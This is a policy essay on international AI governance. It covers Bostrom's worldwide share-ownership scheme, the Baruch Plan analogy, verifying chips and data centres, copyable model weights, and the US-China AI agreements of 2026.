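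Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a Manhattan-style project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and people without savings would own nothing directly in either case, though Bostrom notes that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

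Profits are also easier to share than control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry one vote each and others, perhaps reserved for founders, carry 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, they would account for 91 percent of all votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but a rival government would want to know how the votes were actually divided before it invested.

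A later Congress could break most of the American promises. Bostrom's best safeguard is to put many of the data centres abroad, where the host countries could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. That protection would not depend on American goodwill. He also mentions hardware that several parties could jointly disable.

Bostrom's plan largely avoids the problem of who moves first, because a rival could buy shares without giving up its own program. For the same reason, the plan might not stop a dangerous race. In the version with a single company, he suggests that cooperating governments might help it by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips. China would then be buying into the American project while losing the means to run its own, which is close to the arrangement Boudreaux and his co-authors warn against.

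The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI began in July 2024 and brings together ten organisations, including PauseAI, on a budget of about $7,500 a month. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that prevents superintelligence and serious misuse while reducing the concentration of power. To get this treaty, the coalition is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump, including Vance, Altman and Musk.

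Guerreschi argues that Trump is the one who needs persuading, because Xi Jinping, China's leader, has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. But those calls have not required Xi to give anything up. In 1946 the American president had already made the offer, and the talks still failed. Guerreschi's appeal for funds focuses on who could influence Trump and leaves open who would give up what first. He writes that "it is all in the hands of two men". That may be realistic, but if a treaty depends on private access to one president, Americans could not be said to have chosen it without an open debate in Congress.

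### What could inspectors check?

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium: mines were hard to hide, but prospectors kept finding new deposits | Chips: few companies make the best ones, but they are small and give off no radiation |
| Plant | Separation plants: enormous, but they could make reactor fuel or bomb material | Data centres: the largest use a great deal of power, but the same chips can run old models or train new ones |
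| Product | Bombs: each needs its own uranium or plutonium | Model weights: anyone with one copy can make more |

Chips are the most promising thing to count. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in time. New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Scher and colleagues say that finding the older chips would require combining sales records, power-use data, intelligence and surprise inspections.

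Weights are the hardest to control because people can copy them indefinitely, as Horowitz and Kahn stress in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They add that advanced AI may not always need so many chips.

AI models can be copied, which limits what a leading country can credibly offer. The United States could have dismantled a bomb in front of inspectors and let them take away the plutonium. If it deleted its best AI model in front of Chinese inspectors today, they could not rule out another copy. A promise to stop using a model is therefore worth much less to a rival than moving chips or opening a data centre.

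### Before the lead becomes decisive

An early offer is fairer because the country making it might still lose the race, so it has its own reasons to want limits on whoever wins. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Michael Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war when one side seems close to superintelligence. An American lead of months leaves much more room for this approach than the nuclear monopoly of 1946 did.

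Governments may have no motive to accept burdensome limits on AI until something frightens them. The superpowers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons after they had learned to fear each other's. But by the time governments are frightened enough to agree on AI, one of them may be too far ahead to share, and they cannot count on seeing this coming. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap models, and over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, as evidence that great powers misjudge each other's progress. Making the offer early is therefore safer, even though it is more likely to fail at first.

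Secrecy at home would weaken an offer at any stage. If a government hid an AGI project from most of its own legislators, a rival would have little reason to believe its list of data centres. Inspectors would also lose some of their best sources. Scher and colleagues rely partly on researchers to report forbidden work, but an employee of a classified project could go to prison for reporting it. If Congress passed a law protecting whistleblowers before talks began, foreign governments could read the terms of that protection.

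Even restraint is hard for other countries to recognise when it is secret. In 2026, American officials quietly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. Chinese officials who heard of the request could reasonably have wondered whether the work had stopped or moved inside the government.

Some secrets would still hinder honest cooperation. Ding (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. American openness would also reveal nothing about hidden Chinese projects, so the United States would still need matching disclosures from China.

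### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and China had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that people should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. In September, Altman said a deal to avoid losing control of AI need not be hard and was "like a one-page document".

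Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side. The commitments are nearly identical, apart from Trump's term "super intelligence" in the American text. Huizhong Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs but noted that some experts considered the steps important.

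On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't settle on a definition. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

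These agreements resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues proposed. A channel for reporting accidents is useful and requires each country to give up almost nothing, so neither has to trust the other much. Agreeing to one is therefore weak evidence that either country would stop training a model or open a data centre to inspectors.

The United States also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese commentators had predicted this in July. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. American officials may have good security reasons for the controls, but when a country limits its rival's chips while proposing joint guardrails, the rival may suspect that the guardrails are also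 meant to hold it back.

The United States could also offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. It could let China buy chips for data centres that inspectors monitor, and cut off further supplies if China broke the rules. China would gain something immediately, and the United States would keep some protection, though it could not get back the chips it had already sold.

### If the rival refuses anyway

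Sceptics reply that no sequence of steps will help if China does not want a deal or does not mean to keep one. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argued in 2026 that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid their constraints. The institute expects AI rules to hold back the United States more than China. Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, whoever the rival is.

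The trade record is a good reason to distrust any agreement that depends on Chinese courts or regulators to enforce it. It is a weaker reason to distrust one in which American inspectors can see the chips and the United States can resume training within weeks. Past refusals are also not always final. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, points out that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan but later signed the SALT agreements, which limited both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own, which supports Boudreaux's view that rivals bargain more readily as equals.

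A leader cannot know in advance whether its rival will refuse. It can find out at fairly low risk through small matching steps, because a country that stops after the first batch of data centres has exposed only that batch. The greater danger is a rival that accepts the easy steps and cheats on the hard ones, so the leader needs a plan that works without the rival's cooperation. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States more resilient and better able to counter hostile military AI, whatever course the technology takes. If that enabled the United States to withstand being cheated, it could also risk making the first concession.
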